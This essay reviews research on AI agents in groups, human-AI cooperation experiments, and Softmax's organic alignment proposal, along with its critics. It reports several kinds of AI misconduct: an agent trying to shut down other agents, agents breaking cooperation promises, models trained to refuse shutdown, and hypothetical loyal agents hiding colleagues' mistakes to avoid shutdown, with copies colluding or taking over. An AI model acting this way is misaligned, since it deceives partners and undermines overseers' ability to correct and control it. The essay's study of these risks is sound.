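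They cite an earlier analysis by Lin and colleagues, who found that the agents had formed communities around themes such as philosophy and consciousness without human intervention. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) reports that short chains of contacts connected the agents, as in human networks, but suggests that this might be only a "thin simulacrum" of human behaviour. Zerhoudi and colleagues' measurements mostly support this suggestion.

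| Feature | Measurement |
|---|---|
| Communities | Of 863 with at least ten posts, 12 kept to a topic |
| Profiles | 97.9% of agents never posted in a community that matched their own description |
| Conversations | In 85.6% of threads with comments, nobody replied to a comment |
| Relationships | 3.3% of contacts between agents went both ways |

The community named after chess, for instance, covered everything except chess. Zerhoudi and colleagues compare the last figure with 30 to 60% in human online communities and 22% on Twitter, though the Twitter figure counts follows rather than replies. Their method also missed some deeply nested comments, which probably made conversations look flatter and less mutual than they were. These gaps are unlikely to explain the whole difference.

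Agents resembled one another, and 62% described themselves in terms of AI or technology. Agents with similar training might write similar profiles without ever reading one another's, so the resemblance doesn't by itself show a shared culture.

### Human instructions and lasting influence on Moltbook

Much of the activity followed instructions that people had written. A typical agent on Moltbook runs on OpenClaw, a program that keeps it active on its owner's computer. Every 30 minutes, the agent fetches a checklist from Moltbook and follows it. Every example post in the instructions used the "general" community, which ended up with 63% of all posts. Most of those were automated messages for creating cryptocurrency tokens.

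Zerhoudi and colleagues used archived copies of the instructions to compare agents' behaviour before and after six changes to them. When new limits took effect for agents in their first 24 hours, the average number of first-day actions fell from 32.9 to 4.0. Daily posts fell by 48% after a later version included an instruction not to post just because time had passed. Zerhoudi and colleagues conclude that agents ignore general advice until it becomes an explicit step in the checklist.

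The evidence for this last claim is weaker. The new version also told agents to upvote what they enjoyed, but the share of comments with upvotes rose only from 4.4% to 4.8%. It made replying to activity on their own posts the top priority, but the share of threads in which the post's author took part fell from 13.1% to 12.7%. The researchers had only four days of data after the change, so they may have missed a later effect. Every agent received the new instructions, so there was no comparison group.

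It is harder to tell how much individual owners contributed. Agents' profiles shared only 1.9% of their vocabulary with their owners' profiles on X, so agents didn't simply copy their owners' profiles. But an owner can tell an agent what to post even if their profiles have no words in common. Some accounts may hardly have used a language model. The most active one typically left about a hundredth of a second between actions, which suggests an automated script.

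The agents also had little opportunity for lasting influence, because 92.7% of those with at least five actions were last active more than two days before the collection ended. Agents that stayed might still have changed one another, and counting replies can't rule this out. Zerhoudi and colleagues cite a 2013 experiment in which Muchnik and colleagues upvoted randomly chosen contributions on a human platform, which made further upvotes 32% more likely. Researchers could do the same on Moltbook, or show a post to randomly chosen agents and check weeks later whether they still wrote differently from the rest.

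### Agents that knew one another

Influence is easier to trace in a small group. Shapira et al. (2026), in *Agents of Chaos*, ran six OpenClaw agents for 14 days with email, a chat server and files that preserved their memories, while 20 researchers made requests or tried to mislead them. In one case, a researcher made the same suspicious request to two agents, Doug and Mira. Doug noticed this and warned Mira, and the two agreed on a more cautious policy, although nobody had told them to cooperate.

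Other exchanges depended more on people. After someone prompted it to, Doug taught Mira to download research papers, and the two worked out why Doug's instructions didn't fit Mira's system. When a researcher set up two other agents to answer each other's messages, they continued for about an hour before ending the exchange themselves. Contact between agents could also spread harm. After a user altered a set of rules that one agent, Ash, had helped write, Ash tried to shut down other agents and sent them the altered document.

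Doug and Mira ran on the same model and had the same owner, so Mira might have become suspicious even without the warning. An experimenter could test this by repeating the researcher's requests many times and blocking the warning in half of the trials. If Mira became more cautious only when the warning arrived, and stayed that way for days, that would be good evidence of lasting influence.

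## Experiments on groups that mix people and AI

Doug and Mira agreed on a common policy, but both were AI agents. When a group also includes people, its cooperation depends partly on how those people regard the AI agents. An AI system can be useful to a group without belonging to it. Similarly, a spreadsheet improves a firm's accounts, but bookkeepers neither expect it to do its share nor feel guilty about overworking it. The table distinguishes three roles an AI system might have in a group and lists the measures relevant to each.

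| Role | What it means | Measures |
|---|---|---|
| Useful tool | It improves the results | Quality and speed of work with and without it |
| Good teammate | It does its part and responds to the others | Cooperation with it, agreements, ratings of its reliability |
| Fellow member | The others include it in "we" when they decide what to do | Giving something up for it, guilt about exploiting it, punishing those who wrong it |

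Cooperation is the hardest of these measures to interpret. People who cooperate with an AI agent may see it as a member of the group, or they may just expect it to retaliate if they don't cooperate.

### Taking advantage of a cooperative machine

In 2021, Jurgis Karpus and colleagues reported experiments in which Americans played a game once with either a person or an AI agent. *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* (Karpus, Shirai and colleagues, 2025) compared those results with new ones from Japan. Each sample had about 600 people, and all participants knew whether their partner was a person or an AI agent.

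One game was a trust game. The first player can stop, which gives both players 30 points, or let the second player decide. The second player then either gives both players 70 points or takes 100 and leaves the first player with nothing. The other game was a prisoner's dilemma. The AI agent cooperated as often as people had in the same role.

| | US, human partner | US, AI partner | Japan, human partner | Japan, AI partner |
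|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second player chooses 70 each | 75% | 34% | 66% | 56% |
| Cooperates in the prisoner's dilemma | 49% | 36% | 41% | 42% |

The Americans' behaviour in the trust game wasn't due to mistrust. Most second players had predicted that the AI agent would cooperate, and by the time they chose, they knew that it had. They also felt little guilt about exploiting it, averaging 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 6, compared with 2.5 among the Japanese. In Japan, the difference between human and AI partners was small enough to be due to chance, but the sample was too small to rule out a modest one. There is stronger evidence for the difference between the countries than for any explanation of it.

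These results don't quite show that the Americans excluded the machine from "we". A team reasoner would normally share, because sharing gives the pair 140 points and exploitation gives them 100. But a program can't spend money, and if nobody benefits from its points, someone who asks "what should we do?" could reasonably answer that she should take the 100.

In an online experiment with 1,198 people, von Schenk, Klockmann and Köbis (2023, *Social Preferences Toward Humans and Machines*) found that participants were substantially more generous and reciprocated more when they knew that a person would receive the machine's earnings than when they knew that no one would. People may therefore seem reluctant to cooperate with machines partly because they reasonably judge that not cooperating hurts no one. Generosity towards a machine may also be generosity towards the person who receives its earnings.

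### Talking to a language model

The agents in those games couldn't talk. In *Playing Against the Machine*, Anwar and Georgalos (2026) had 234 people play repeated prisoner's dilemmas, most of them against GPT-5.2, which the instructions identified as an AI chatbot. Each player got 30 points if both cooperated and 17 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 37 and the other player got nothing. After each round, the game had an 80% chance of continuing. Everyone played seven games, and the AI had no memory of earlier ones.

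| Partner and chat | People's own cooperation | Both players cooperated |
|---|---|---|
| AI, no chat | 49% | 45% |
| AI, chat before each game | 84% | 81% |
| AI, chat before every round | 85% | 83% |
| Human, chat before every round | About 77% | 69% |

A single conversation before the game raised cooperation by 35 percentage points, and further conversations added almost nothing. Anwar and Georgalos suggest that there was little left for later conversations to repair, because GPT-5.2 almost always started by cooperating and rarely defected first.

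People cooperated at least as much with the AI as with another person, but the experiment's design may partly explain this. The people who chatted with the AI played in Lancaster, while those who played the AI without chat and those who played each other were in Birmingham. Anwar and Georgalos doubt that the difference in location mattered, since the two laboratories recruit similar students. It is unlikely to explain a gain of 35 points, but it could explain the AI's advantage of about 8 points over human partners. That advantage was also no longer statistically clear in the last three games.

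Self-interest could also explain the cooperation, as in other repeated games. If the partner would stop cooperating after a defection, a player who defects gains 7 points now but loses 13 in every later round. This gives players good reason to cooperate even if they think of the AI as a mere machine. The second players in the trust game had no such reason, because the game ended with their choice.

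The players' strategies are only weak evidence that people were more forgiving towards the AI. When players could chat before every round, the most common strategy against a person was tit-for-tat, in which a player copies the partner's last move, while the most common strategy against the AI was unconditional cooperation. With only one chat before each game, the most common strategy against the AI was to cooperate until it defected and then defect for the rest of the game. Anwar and Georgalos acknowledge that so much cooperation makes these strategies hard to separate, because if the partner never defects, a player who would retaliate behaves the same way as one who never would.

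Wang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly*, removed the threat of retaliation by giving each player a new partner in every round. Their 1,152 participants, students in three Chinese cities, exchanged two messages each with a person or a GPT-4 agent before each of ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma. The researchers gave each agent one of three personas. The cooperative persona's goal was the best joint result, the selfish persona's was the most for itself, and the fair persona's was a balance of the two with a slight preference for itself.

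Only the fair agents got as much cooperation as human partners. The cooperative agents always kept their promises, but people often promised to cooperate with them and then defected. This fits the American results in the trust game, where people also exploited a machine that had cooperated. The pattern was the same whether participants knew that the partner was a machine or only that it might be one.

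Wang and colleagues found that people cooperated most with agents that occasionally broke promises, and suggest that this made the agents seem more human. The evidence for this explanation is limited because the agents' personas may have differed in other ways, such as how they argued for cooperation. A better test would give all agents the same messages and vary only how often they broke promises.

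Participants rated the fair agents as more trustworthy, likeable and fair than human partners, but broke promises to these agents more often than to people. A person can evidently consider an AI agent a good teammate and still feel less bound by an agreement with it, whether or not an AI can be party to a joint commitment.

### Norms of helping and punishing

A group's norms also cover how members treat one another when a third party is watching. *Trust within human-machine collectives depends on the perceived consensus about cooperative norms* (Makovi, Sargsyan and colleagues, 2023) reports online experiments on this with 7,917 people. A helper could share money with a beneficiary who had none. If the helper kept everything, a punisher could give up a quarter of their own money to take away half of the helper's. A trustor saw what the helper or punisher had done and decided how much money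 to entrust to that player.

The table compares human and bot beneficiaries when the other players were people. The gain in trust is how much more trustors sent to someone who shared or punished than to someone who didn't, as a percentage of the trustor's money.

| | Human beneficiary | Bot beneficiary |
|---|---|---|
| Helpers who shared | 86% | 59% |
| Punishers who punished a failure to share | 48% | 27% |
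| Gain in trust from sharing | 54 points | 36 points |
| Gain in trust from punishing | 21 points | 5 points |

People shared less with bots, and others punished them less for refusing. Sharing and punishing also earned people less trust when the beneficiary was a bot, so they had less reason to do either.

However, when the helper kept everything, 42% of people punished a bot and 48% punished a human, a difference that could be due to chance. Bots that punished selfish people also gained about as much trust as human punishers did. Participants therefore enforced the group's norms against bots almost as strictly as against people, but did much less to protect bots from others. Membership usually involves both following the rules and being protected by them, so participants treated bots only partly as members.

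Makovi and colleagues thought that people might be unsure what others consider right in a mixed group. They told some trustors that most participants in an earlier study believed helpers should share. In one experiment, this message increased the trust bots gained by sharing, from a gain of 44 points to 55. In another, it increased the trust people gained by sharing with bots, from a gain of 37 points to 46. But each effect appeared in only one of the experiments, and the analysis included only trustors who believed the message. Learning what others think probably strengthens the effect of sharing somewhat, though it is unclear when.

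Rewards and punishments may also help. In *Rewards and punishments help humans overcome biases against cooperation partners* (Makovi, Bonnefon and colleagues, 2025), nearly 2,000 people played a repeated public goods game. Letting players either reward or punish each other increased cooperation with partners they believed were machines, but it remained lower than with partners they believed were human. Letting them do both closed the gap.

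People may also treat a machine differently when it is one member among several. In *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human-AI Cooperation*, Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut (2026) had groups of three people play a public goods game with a simple program, and labeled the program either a human or an AI. Each of the 236 participants received 100 tokens per round for ten rounds and saw only the group's total contribution. Each token contributed returned 0.375 tokens to every player.

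Contributions in the two conditions differed by less than half a token on average, and the data rule out a difference of more than about 4 tokens. But the design made it hard for the fourth player to affect what people gave. Even whether the program contributed everything or nothing made no clear difference. The result shows that people will cooperate in a group that includes an AI when they can't see who did what, but not that they would treat an identifiable AI colleague like a human one.

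### Common labels and a common fate

Surveys after these games give some idea of whether people thought of the AI as a member of the group. In the experiment by Mutzner and colleagues, people in groups with a declared AI generally regarded it as part of the team, but more as a tool than as a teammate. Most also said they wouldn't blame it for a failure. This may be out of loyalty, or because people don't usually blame tools. To tell the difference, researchers could ask whom participants would blame instead, and whether they would blame a human teammate for the same mistake.

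Other experiments tried to create a sense of membership. In 1996, Clifford Nass, B. J. Fogg and Youngme Moon had 56 people work on a task with a computer. They gave some participants a team identity shared with the computer, and told some that they and the computer depended on each other for their results. People who thought they depended on the computer saw it as a teammate, rated its information more highly and followed its suggestions more often. The shared identity alone had none of these effects.

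The common fate may have worked by giving people a practical reason to listen to the computer, since their results depended on it, whether or not they regarded it as one of "us". The experiment therefore distinguishes the effect of the label from that of mutual dependence, but it doesn't show whether the dependence worked through identification or self-interest. It also had too few participants to rule out a small effect of the label.

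Later work suggests that labels can affect how people treat machines. *Cooperation with autonomous machines through culture and emotion* (2019) reports that people cooperated less with machines than with people, but that giving the machine a virtual face of the participant's own ethnicity reduced this bias in both the United States and Japan. The machine's emotional expressions had more effect than its apparent culture. In a 2017 experiment by Marlena Fraune and colleagues, people on teams that included robots treated the robots on their own team better than the humans on the other team. Favoring a robot over a person because of its team comes closer to treating it as a member than rating it highly does.

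A preference for one's own team doesn't show team reasoning, just as it didn't among Tajfel's schoolboys. Researchers could adapt the choice between several tens and one nine, telling some participants that their AI partner belongs to their team and others that it doesn't. If those told that the AI was on their team chose the nine more often, but both groups made the same predictions about the AI, that would be better evidence that they were reasoning as "we".

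People also apply social categories from outside the group to machines. Bazazi, Karpus and Yasseri (2025), in *AI's assigned gender affects human-AI cooperation*, found that people show similar gender biases towards AI and human partners. Making an AI agent seem more human to encourage cooperation may therefore also encourage people to discriminate.

### What people and AI produce together

Studies of performance mostly test whether AI is a useful tool. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people and AI together did worse than whichever of the two did better alone. Combinations were more promising for creating content than for making decisions. MIT Sloan reports that they were also more promising for tasks at which people outperformed the AI.

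This comparison is demanding. Suppose a doctor working alone diagnoses 70% of cases correctly, an AI system diagnoses 90%, and the two together diagnose 85%. The system has helped the doctor a great deal, but her patients would have done better with the system alone. The result counts as a success only if the pair is compared with the doctor alone. Most of the experiments also predate current language models, so the average is weak evidence of how well people work with today's systems.

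In *The Cybernetic Teammate*, Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 791 professionals at Procter & Gamble, a consumer goods company, to work on real product problems alone or with a colleague, and with or without AI. People working alone with AI did as well as pairs without it. Without AI, technical staff tended to propose technical solutions and commercial staff commercial ones, but AI made both groups' proposals less one-sided.

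Warwick Business School's *AI-Team* takes this as a reason to see AI as a teammate, because AI can fill roles that colleagues usually fill. The main result supports a narrower claim, that AI can replace some of what a colleague contributes to a piece of work. Participants using AI also reported more positive feelings, which might make them want to work with it again. But people can enjoy using a tool, and neither finding shows that participants would give anything up for the AI or feel they owed it something.

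Ju and Aral (2025), in *Collaborating with AI Agents*, came closer to testing AI as a teammate. They had over 2,000 people make advertisements, either with another person or with an AI agent that could chat and edit the work. People paired with an agent produced more per person and wrote better text, while pairs of people produced better images. Advertisements from the two kinds of team performed about equally well when they ran online.

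Output per person favours the mixed teams because it counts only the human member. If two people make ten advertisements and a person working with an agent makes eight, the mixed team has made fewer in total but more per person, eight rather than five. This is the right measure for an employer who wants to know what a worker can produce, but it doesn't show that a mixed pair works better as a pair. People also sent fewer social messages to agents than to human partners. That may have saved time, but such talk can build loyalty in human groups. Dawes, van de Kragt and Orbell found that strangers gave more to their own group after ten minutes of discussion.

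### Longer relationships, real stakes and more capable agents

Most of these groups lasted for minutes or hours. The GPT-5.2 partner kept no memory of earlier games, and players in the Chinese experiment never knowingly met the same partner twice. The experiments therefore leave out much of what sustains cooperation in a village. After months of shared work, an AI colleague with a lasting memory might come to seem like a member of the group, or people might become more willing to exploit it once they learned how it responds. Researchers could test this by keeping mixed teams together for several months and regularly erasing the AI agents' memories in half of them.

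AI agents in these experiments also had little or nothing of their own to lose. The experiment by von Schenk and colleagues shows that people care who receives a machine's earnings, but a human beneficiary is different from an agent with its own stake in the group. An experimenter could let an agent keep part of the group's earnings to pay for computing time on later tasks, and tell only some participants. If those participants shared more with the agent, they might be responding to its stake, though some might give more only because a better-equipped agent would be more useful to them later. The experimenter could remove that motive by having the agent spend its earnings only on tasks for strangers.

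Vaccaro and colleagues' results suggest that when a group's AI members are much more capable than its human members, the people may add little to the work and could make it worse. They might also be unable to tell whether an agent had done its share, so they couldn't punish it for cheating. Most of the experiments on cooperation test whether people exploit AI agents, but with more capable agents it is at least as important to test whether the agents exploit people. The selfish GPT-4 agents already reached agreements to cooperate about as often as human partners did, and then frequently broke them. People responded by cooperating less, but they could do so only because the game showed them each partner's choice after every round.

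## The proposal to align humans and AI as members of one whole

Softmax proposes to make people and AI agents members of one whole whose flourishing they all want. This is an alternative to controlling AI agents more tightly, which is the obvious response if they may outmatch the people they work with.

### The argument for organic alignment

Softmax's *Align to flourish* gives the argument, which has four steps.

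1. Alignment between individuals is a matter of sharing fundamental goals.
2. Individuals who depend on one another can come to share the goal that their group as a whole develops and flourishes. Softmax calls this organic alignment.
3. Cells do this when they form a body, and people do it in families, teams and nations. Liver cells and muscle cells do different things all day, but they share the deeper goal of the organism's flourishing.
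4. AI agents that learn can do it too, first with one another in small groups and eventually with people.

"Alignment" has a broad sense here. It covers any individuals who share goals, not just AI systems that pursue what people want.

Softmax contrasts this process with steering, in which an AI system obeys a person or follows a set of rules. Steering goes wrong when the person or the rules are wrong, and Softmax argues that this is more likely with smarter systems. If so, steering works best on weak systems, which need it least. An agent that keeps learning how to fit into its group should instead get better at aligning itself as it gets smarter.

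The third step is weaker than it looks. Cells in a body descend from one egg, firms rely on pay and dismissal, and the student in the space race served his country's aim without caring about it. These groups hold together in different ways, so they don't show that a shared goal of flourishing holds them together. Evolution also can't plan a design from the top down, so the fact that it keeps producing such groups is little evidence that engineers should copy them. The contrast with steering is also too sharp. Some researchers who want people to supervise capable AI systems with the help of other AI systems also expect their method to improve as the systems do.

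### Softmax's games

Softmax trains many agents together by reinforcement learning in simple game worlds. If small groups learn to align, each group would act as a larger agent, and these larger agents would train with one another. Softmax hopes to repeat this until the agents can align with people. The plan needs a mathematical theory of how agents combine into larger agents. Softmax is trying to develop one, as is Kulveit, who says nobody has one yet.

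Softmax's *The Alignment League Benchmark* describes games that score agents as teams. In the first, Cogs vs Clips, agents run an asteroid colony. They gather resources, make the products the colony lives on and defend them from a rogue swarm. They can communicate only by moving and showing picture symbols, so they have to infer what their teammates are trying to do. The benchmark puts agents into teams at random, so good and bad luck with partners should even out over many games. If the teams that include a certain agent then average 60 points and the others average 50, that agent is probably a good teammate.

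This is a sensible way to find agents that help a team. But since the score belongs to the whole team, an agent that only wants points has the same reason to help as one that cares about the team. To tell them apart, an experimenter could train agents this way and then let one earn more by betraying its teammates. Softmax plans to add games in which agents have to develop shared goals, and to include human participants.

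People already take part in Softmax's newer games, called coworlds, by entering their own AI agents in ranked leagues. Softmax's *Build and evaluate agents in Coworlds* presents the games as a way to study how agents learn to cooperate, specialise and form effective groups. Softmax claims that skills the agents learn in the games, such as negotiation, carry over to the real world.

As of October 2026, Softmax's *Essays and research* lists no paper with experimental results to support this. The newest items are two essays by David Bloomin and Softmax co-founder Emmett Shear. *Origins of Trust* contrasts two theories of where trust in AI systems comes from, and *The Field of AI Alignment* compares the main approaches and their weaknesses. The fourth step of the argument is therefore still a hypothesis. The networks that Weis and colleagues trained with varied partners learned to cooperate,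 but by extorting one another, without adopting a common goal.

### The button poll

In *Red Button, Blue Button*, Agarwal (2026) makes Softmax's case for training AI agents in social reasoning. He starts with a poll that spread online, in which everyone presses a red or a blue button. If more than half press blue, everyone lives. Otherwise, only those who pressed red live.

Red guarantees the presser's own survival, so someone who cares only about herself has no reason to press blue. But everyone survives only if all press red or more than half press blue, and Agarwal points out that the second is easier to achieve. If 1,001 people all mean to press blue, up to 500 of them can press red by mistake without anyone dying, whereas if they all mean to press red, each person who presses blue by mistake dies.

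He reports that AI models tended to choose blue when they answered quickly and red when they reasoned at length, often because red is never worse for whoever presses it. He doesn't consider this conclusive, since small changes in wording change the answers.

Agarwal accepts the reasoning for red but calls it incomplete, because the best choice depends on the population one is in. A calculation supports this. Suppose one of the 1,001 values every life equally, including her own, and thinks any number of blue votes among the other 1,000 is equally likely. There is a 500/1,001 chance that fewer than 500 of them press blue, in which case pressing blue kills her and saves nobody. There is a 1/1,001 chance that exactly 500 do, in which case her blue vote saves 500 people. The expected loss and gain are both 500/1,001 of a life, so she should be indifferent. Any evidence that the vote will be close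 favours blue, and evidence of a large red majority favours red. Agarwal thinks red is better under most assumptions, which seems too strong for someone who cares about the others.

He attributes the models' narrow reasoning to their training. AI companies reward models for pleasing human raters and for solving mathematics and coding problems, and neither reward teaches a model to reason about other reasoners. He proposes "reinforcement learning from social evolution", in which agents would train in environments with real bargaining, reputations and coalitions. He compares this to coding, where models improved greatly once they could learn from running their programs.

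The comparison fails when deciding what to reward, because a high team score doesn't show that the team did anything good, whereas running a program can show that it works. The agents in the AI consultancy that Shen and colleagues studied worked well together partly because they ignored colleagues who raised ethical concerns.

Agarwal concedes that life among many agents has a "blotted" record, which includes cancer, arms races, slavery, factory farming and the risk of nuclear war. He adds that AI agents might learn to cheat and hide their motives faster than people do, and might get stuck in group dynamics that are hard to steer. He answers that a world of many AI agents may be coming anyway, and that even a single powerful AI would have to deal with people and institutions. This is a good reason to study how groups of agents go wrong, but a weaker reason to train agents in social skills,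 because an agent that understands others well can also use that understanding to deceive them.

### Training for a world that reacts

In *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (2026), Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, also want AI systems to learn among other agents that adapt. They call current AI development solipsistic because it treats the world as a source of data and feedback that doesn't react to the system. In their example, three competing AI booking services learn to make phantom reservations to secure seats for their users, and the restaurants' AI systems respond by overbooking. Fully booked restaurants end up with empty tables and hundreds of people can't get dinner, although every system did what it was designed to do.

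In the usual model of a single agent, the probability of reaching state *s′* after taking action *a* in state *s* is *P*(*s′*|*s*, *a*), whatever policy the agent follows. Once the agent is in use, others notice its policy *π* and adapt, so the probability depends on that policy and becomes *P*π(*s′*|*s*, *a*). Trivedi and colleagues call the resulting failure self-undermining, because the more a system exploits a pattern, the more reason others have to change that pattern.

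They argue that even a highly capable system would struggle to predict these reactions, because its release creates unprecedented situations, people react to the predictions themselves, and there are too many possible combinations of reactions to work through. Even if prediction succeeded, people might reject decisions they had no chance to contest.

The argument shows that a system tested on a fixed world can fail in one that reacts, but not that the system will be uncooperative. Its developers could retrain it every day on other people's reactions, and it could use what it learned to exploit those people. Learning among others doesn't guarantee a good result either. Trivedi and colleagues themselves cite pricing algorithms that learned alongside one another and came to charge more than competitive prices.

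The proposal doesn't require a shared goal, so it is less demanding than Softmax's. Cooperation here means the process through which a society settles on good stable arrangements and avoids bad ones, and it can include competition. The recommendations are to test AI systems against partners that adapt, design institutions for these systems, and protect people's skills and freedom to choose.

They also doubt that competition will make AI systems cooperative without such design. Competition can do this under conditions like those in a village, but AI agents often deal with one another anonymously, and a company can retrain a system or run it through a shell company that hides who is responsible. This is also a problem for Softmax's analogy, because the human groups in the analogy usually do have village-like conditions.

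### One agent or many copies

To check whether an AI agent meets the conditions for membership, we first have to know what the agent is. *The Pando Problem*, by Kulveit, takes its name from Pando, a grove in Utah of about 47,000 genetically identical trees that grow from one root system. Pando can be counted as many trees or one organism, depending on the purpose. Similarly, "the AI" might mean a character that the model plays, the trained model or a whole family of models. A human body usually has one mind and one set of motives, so the question rarely arises for people.

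The answer affects what an AI system will protect. In *The Role of Self-Concept in Language Models*, Hao and Ho (2026) trained five open models on statements about what "I" refers to. In one version, "I" referred to the model's weights, the numbers that training produces. In others, it referred to the process running at that moment, the model's family, its goal or its preferences. The statements said when the self would end but not that this would be bad. Hao and Ho then gave the models written scenarios that proposed ending each of these things, and asked whether an identical copy was the same individual.

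| What the model learned it was | Rise in refusals to end that thing | Said an identical copy was itself |
|---|---|---|
| Its weights | 45 points | 70% |
| The running process | 52 points | 0% |
| Its family of models | 27 points | 39% |
| Its goal | 8 points | 80% |
| Its preferences | 24 points | 83% |

Before this training, the models called the copy the same individual in fewer than 1% of answers. The models that could regard a copy as themselves agreed to be shut down and replaced by one in 74 to 95% of cases, compared with 47% before the training. The models only chose between written options, so the experiment doesn't show how they would act if they could resist.

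The version that identified with its family is the closest to what Softmax wants. It became 17 to 35 points less likely to defend its own weights, process, goal or preferences, much as a cell might give way to the body. But its family consisted only of other models. Hao and Ho also found that models with control over a successor tended to build it as a continuation of themselves. An AI agent might therefore come to belong to a whole that excludes people. The agents on the message board in July 2026 appealed to a "collective" that no person had joined. Researchers could use Hao and Ho's method to train a model to regard a team of humans and AIs as itself, then check whether it protected the human members as well as its copies.

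### Would an AI agent share the group's fate?

The cells of a body usually die with it, but an AI system can outlast an organization it works in. Suppose a hospital uses an AI system that also works in 999 other hospitals. If the hospital closes, its staff lose their jobs, while the AI system loses a thousandth of its work and its weights are unaffected. The system would lose everything it took itself to be only if it identified with the process running in that hospital.

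Developers can create a shared fate during training. *Different senses in which two AIs can be "the same"* points out that they could let Claude and GPT take turns and reward them as a single player. They could also reward two copies of one model for their combined work on a mathematics problem. The reward could also depend on how well the people in the group do.

The disposition might persist after the rewards stop, just as people get angry at free riders even when they don't benefit from punishing them. This is plausible for a system whose weights stay fixed. But Softmax wants agents that never stop learning, and such an agent would keep responding to its current rewards. If betraying the group is rewarded more after deployment, the effects of training on shared rewards may not last.

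### Can a group sanction an AI agent?

*Is hallucination really why AI cannot be trusted?*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, offers the hypothesis that people can trust one another without seeing into each other's minds because a group corrects members who deviate. No improvement in an AI's training would supply this correction by a group. The hypothesis fits the evidence from villages and firms.

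A group could create sanctions for AI agents. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) treats personhood as a bundle of rights and responsibilities that a society can assign separately. It draws on maritime law, which lets a court arrest a ship when it cannot reach the owner, and sell the ship to pay for the damage. A court could similarly seize an AI agent's money or halt its software. For anyone to bring a claim against the agent, it would need a stable identity, through a public register or a cryptographic address.

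Seizure would stop the harm and might compensate the victims. Deterrence is harder, because arresting a ship deters its owner, while an AI agent without an owner would be deterred only if it cared about what the court took. Hao and Ho's results suggest that whether it would care depends on what it identifies with. Deleting one copy would threaten a model that identified with the running process, but not one that identified with its weights. The court would also have to find every copy, which is harder than finding a ship.

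### Would a more capable AI still need people?

Organic alignment starts from mutual dependence. AI systems currently depend on people for electricity, chips, money and instructions, but this may not last. In the studies that Vaccaro and colleagues reviewed, people and AI working together already did worse, on average, than the better of the two working alone. If AI systems could also run their own power plants and factories, Softmax's second step would no longer apply to them.

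Human dependence may grow in the meantime. Trivedi and colleagues describe a hospital where junior radiologists learn from an AI system's annotations and senior ones lose the skills they no longer practise. The doctors then miss the same errors the system misses, and the system learns from their approval. After some years, the hospital couldn't do without the system, which would gain little from the doctors.

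Engineers could deliberately keep people and AI systems dependent on each other, for example by requiring several people to approve any new data centre. But this would be a form of steering, since the AI systems would need people only because of a rule that people enforced.

### Would the whole protect its human members?

A whole may flourish while treating some of its members badly. A body kills damaged cells and sheds healthy skin, and snowflake yeast evolved cells that die so that the cluster can reproduce. Nobody thinks this wrongs the cells. If the only goal is for the group to flourish, replacing its slowest members may serve that goal, and in a group with very capable AI agents, those members would be people.

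Softmax could define the whole's flourishing to include the good of each member. A family isn't flourishing in any ordinary sense if its children go hungry so that the house looks splendid. But the biological examples don't support this richer goal, so it would need a separate justification and a test of whether agents had learned it. Kulveit hopes for a theory of how a whole can be kind to its parts, which would help here.

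A duty to care for an ancestor is one possible basis for protection that doesn't depend on usefulness. Leibo and colleagues describe the Whanganui River in New Zealand, which became a legal person in 2017. Local Māori regard the river as an ancestor that has already done its part by shaping who they are, and their duty is to care for it in return. Leibo and colleagues suggest that people might one day see an AI system this way. AI systems could conceivably also see humans as ancestors, since they learned most of what they know from human writing, but nothing suggests that training in games would produce such an attitude.

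### Cancer, coups and the critics

Critics also ask whether a group of AI agents would stay aligned under attack. If destroying is much easier than defending, a few hostile agents could overwhelm many cooperative ones. Shear replied to one critic online that an organically aligned group needs members who try to stay aligned and are good at it, plus an immune system for when that fails. He compared failures of organic alignment to cancer and failures of hierarchical alignment to coups. In his view, an AI system that tries to take over everything has already become cancerous.

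The comparison is useful because it covers failures of both approaches and suggests that organic failures start small. However, copies of one model share its flaws, whereas mutations usually arise in one cell at a time. If each of 1,000 agents has an independent 1% chance of turning against the group, about 10 will turn and the other 990 can restrain them. If all 1,000 are copies that respond alike, there is a 99% chance that none turns and a 1% chance that all do. The expected number is 10 in both cases, but the copies all turn at once, as in a coup, leaving no healthy agents to act as the immune system.

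Copies of a model may also be poor at policing one another. Kulveit suggests holding a toothpick in each hand and making the hands fight. A real fight is hard because each hand "knows" too much about what the other will do, but a staged one is easy. Copies that check one another's work might likewise appear to check it without really doing so. Using models from different developers would help, if their training differed enough for them to make different mistakes.

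A slower danger is that agents that neglect people will outcompete those that don't. If one group of AI agents grows by 10% a year and another grows by 9% because it uses some of its resources for people, the first will be about two and a half times as large after a century, or much sooner if growth is faster. Critics argue that neglectful groups would win unless something with power over every group punished neglect, and that neglect is easier to hide than to detect. The immune system Shear proposes might punish it, but would need more power than any group it restrained. Village monitors can usually handle an offender because no villager is far more capable than the rest, but an AI group might be.

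Agents in Softmax's research could get better at predicting and influencing others before anyone knows whether they share a group's goals or cooperate only while they benefit, even though Softmax describes its plan as "capabilities growth that leads with organic alignment the whole way". Softmax could reduce this risk by moving to larger groups only after agents had turned down chances to gain by betrayal, including chances they had no reason to think were tests.

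### Combining steering and membership

Most human groups use both steering and membership, which Softmax presents as competing approaches. A good nurse cares about her patients and also follows the hospital's rules, and the hospital can suspend her if she breaks them. Agarwal seems to accept a combination for AI agents. He says it is important that they obey users, follow a written constitution and permit shutdown, and that an aligned system must also stay open to correction by a changing network of people and institutions.

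An AI's care for the group and people's ability to switch it off could each make up for some failures of the other. An AI that cared about the group could object to a harmful order, and people could switch it off if it stopped caring. Softmax's objection to steering would still apply to the people who controlled the switch. The group could reduce the risk they posed by making them answer to its members, as the monitors did in nearly all of the successful cases that Cox and colleagues reviewed.

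Training agents to follow rules and training them for membership could also interfere with each other. Loyal agents might hide a colleague's mistakes to save it from shutdown, while training to follow rules might discourage agents from objecting to bad orders. Researchers could measure this by training some agents to follow rules, some for membership and some for both, then putting them into mixed teams. A supervisor would sometimes order the shutdown of a useful agent and sometimes give an order that would harm a human member. The combination would work if the agents trained for both accepted the shutdown as readily as those trained only to follow rules, and protected the person as reliably as those trained only for membership.
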